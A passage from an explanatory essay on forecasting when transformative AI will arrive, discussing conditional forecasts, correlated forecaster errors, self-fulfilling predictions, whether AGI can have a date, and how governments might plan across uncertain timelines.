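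A milestone also has to distinguish between competing forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could do a growing share of AI research without speeding it up, because the extra help may be needed just to maintain the current pace. A rising share would then be consistent with both fast and slow forecasts.

Conditional questions can show in advance how informative a milestone would be. A forecaster gives three numbers: the chance that the milestone happens by a certain date, the chance of transformative AI within five years if it does, and the chance if it doesn't. Someone who answers 31%, 77% and 9% considers the milestone very informative. Someone who answers 31%, 32% and 29% considers it nearly irrelevant, and shouldn't announce a new timeline when it happens. Both sets of answers imply an overall chance of about 30%, which can be compared with the forecaster's stated overall chance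 to check for consistency. The answers are most useful if the forecaster publishes them beforehand, because it is easy to decide afterward that a result meant a lot or nothing.

Another reason governments need conditional forecasts is that an official who hears only that something has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any decision would change that probability. Sarma and colleagues prefer to ask how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic choices.

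They also suggest milestones that should make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy much. People struggle to choose thresholds in advance and then argue about what crossing them means.

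Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to the threshold. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has reached it without the evidence the company redacted.

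### When different methods agree

Surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this consistency as a strong signal. They rate six kinds of evidence by how robust they are:

| Evidence | Rating | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | The resources available for training AI |
| Capital investment | High | The industry's belief in near-term progress |
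| Forecasts moving earlier | High | The direction of change across several methods |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Whether models still improve predictably with more computing power and data |
| Specific dates | Low | The best guesses of particular methods |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Possible changes in GDP and employment |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. High ratings for capital investment mean that companies clearly believe in near-term progress, but not that they are right or that they expect transformative AI. The table therefore supports taking the direction of the forecasts seriously while treating any particular year as tentative.

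The high mark for forecasts moving earlier depends on how independent the methods really are. The value of agreement can be calculated in a simple case. Let n forecasts be equally accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then the average of the forecasts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

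independent forecasts:

| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of forecasts is more informative than two independent ones. Adding one forecaster with different data and assumptions would help more than adding 90 who use the same data and assumptions as the others.

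AI forecasters share models and judgments. The three methods for dating the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* all rely on one simulation. The evidence Kokotajlo cites suggested that coding uplift doubles about every three and a half months, but he chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring to people with good judgment may well make each forecast more accurate, but it also makes agreement between forecasts less informative.

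Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They want competing models built on different assumptions to test whether the apparent agreement reflects the evidence or a shared error. They support the agreement with a European assessment that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but they describe it as a review of the same evidence, so it adds little. Their report has similar ties. Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts it discusses, gave feedback on it, as did the skeptic Arvind Narayanan, and language models from three AI companies drafted most of the text.

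The shorter timelines that several well-known forecasters adopted within days of one another in November 2026 are best counted as one piece of evidence, because they were all responding to the same METR report. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, they will all have been wrong for the same reason. Agreement means more between people who start far apart. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different median dates for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, though Ord notes that their distributions overlapped a lot. By March 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

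### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Some forecasts come true partly because people believe them. The best-known example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In the 1960s he noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and chip companies came to treat the trend as a schedule. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies, investors and governments could all plan for the same pace. Any company that fell behind expected to lose to its competitors.

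Engineers spent decades and a great deal of money making sure that Moore's law held. Sarma and colleagues mention it as a case where extrapolating a trend worked reasonably well, but because of that effort, its success is weaker evidence that people can extrapolate trends nobody is trying to sustain.

AI forecasts can work the same way. A forecast of early AGI attracts money and talented people, and both speed up progress. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal as well as a prediction, and the company can spend more if it falls behind. A forecast of late AGI may reduce investment or make governments complacent about safety.

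Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman researcher in 2027 and called for a pause in the same post, so they would presumably be glad if a pause proved them wrong. Suppose the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is 60% without a pause and zero with one. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 30%, the overall chance falls from 54% to 42%, and the forecast is useful because of that reduction.

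The condition that nobody slows development deals with this problem, but it makes the forecast harder to grade. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, the forecasters could say that companies had slowed down, and critics could say that the companies had merely run into difficulties. Forecasters can prevent this argument by defining a slowdown in advance, for example as a cut of a stated size in the computing power that leading companies use for research.

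### Whether AGI can have a date

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive, because AGI is not a coherent thing that could have an arrival date. AI can write code like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. If its abilities stay this uneven, forecasters will have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the separate abilities into one.

Sarma and colleagues reply that the idea is coherent if AGI means doing every task at the level of a human expert. Under that definition, AGI arrives when AI's weakest ability reaches that level, however uneven its abilities are. They accept that unevenness makes progress hard to interpret, because an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far away, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

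This answer preserves the concept but makes it somewhat less useful. If the definition covers every task, the date of AGI depends on the task that is hardest for AI, which may matter little to anyone. AI that can do everything except care for toddlers could transform the economy years before it counts as AGI.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defends vague terms like AGI with an analogy. Hikers climbing a mountain whose peak is above the clouds can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, though they all agree later that they passed through it. They still benefited from the idea of the cloud, because they knew to bring ropes. Vague terms are likewise most useful at a distance, when people are planning the route, and least useful at the edge of the cloud. Ord thinks AI is already near this edge, since a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems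 count as AGI.

Disagreement about when AGI has arrived seems to matter more for near-term forecasts than for long-range ones. If people would disagree by five years, a forecast of 2060 would lose little because its uncertainty is already measured in decades, but a forecast of 2027 would lose nearly all its meaning. Anyone making a near-term claim therefore has good reason to name a narrower capability, as Lifland and colleagues did.

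Vagueness also affects policy advice. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Sarma and colleagues think the field may lack shared standards of evidence, as sciences sometimes do before they settle on a common theory. In that case, more data might not end the disputes. They conclude that forecasters should state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities instead of one threshold.

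### Planning without knowing the date

Ord and RAND's researchers agree that people should plan for many possible dates. Ord describes two mistakes he considers common in government. The first is to pick whichever credible timeline is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't ignore the risk just because experts also think it may not erupt. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude responses.

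Planning for a range of dates includes preparing for late ones. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Ord expects a world with different political leaders, perhaps different leading AI companies after a bubble has burst, and possibly a China that makes its own advanced chips. Plans that depend on the details of 2026 may not work in that world. A longer wait also gives slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, time to produce results. Ord thinks a new book needs about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI by then at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

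The main reply is that early dates deserve more weight than their probability, because action matters more if AI comes soon. Society would be least prepared, and few people now work on the problem, so each of them makes a larger difference. A small example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that a person must choose between two projects, whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives:

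| | Arrives within five years | Arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 10 | 4 |
| Slow project | 0 | 10 |

The quick project is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 37.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% should choose the slow project, and someone whom new evidence has moved to 41% should choose the quick one. If work done before an early arrival matters three times as much, the 10 in the upper left becomes 30, and the quick project is better at any chance above about 17%, which includes Ord's one in five. People who agree about the dates can therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about how much more their work would matter in the early case.

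Ord accepts part of this reply. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival, and he agrees the present neglect of AI safety can outweigh the risk that slow work comes too late. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on early dates. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

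Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument for preparing early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced useful expertise and ways of testing AI. They also present objections. Hasty regulation can favor large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any spending on precautions, because there is always some chance of catastrophe.

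One approach is for governments to start with measures that are worthwhile on any timeline, such as building technical expertise and the ability to evaluate new AI systems, and to time other measures by the evidence relevant to each. Security agencies should respond when a dangerous capability exists, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat even before it is sold. Changes to labor policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but governments need to prepare them sooner because better unemployment insurance and retraining programs can take years to set up.

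This approach is most persuasive for arrival dates in the 2030s and later. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines, most of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They therefore recommend starting immediately on whatever can be done quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says that a plan should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, but should include a fallback in case the crucial events have not happened by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.
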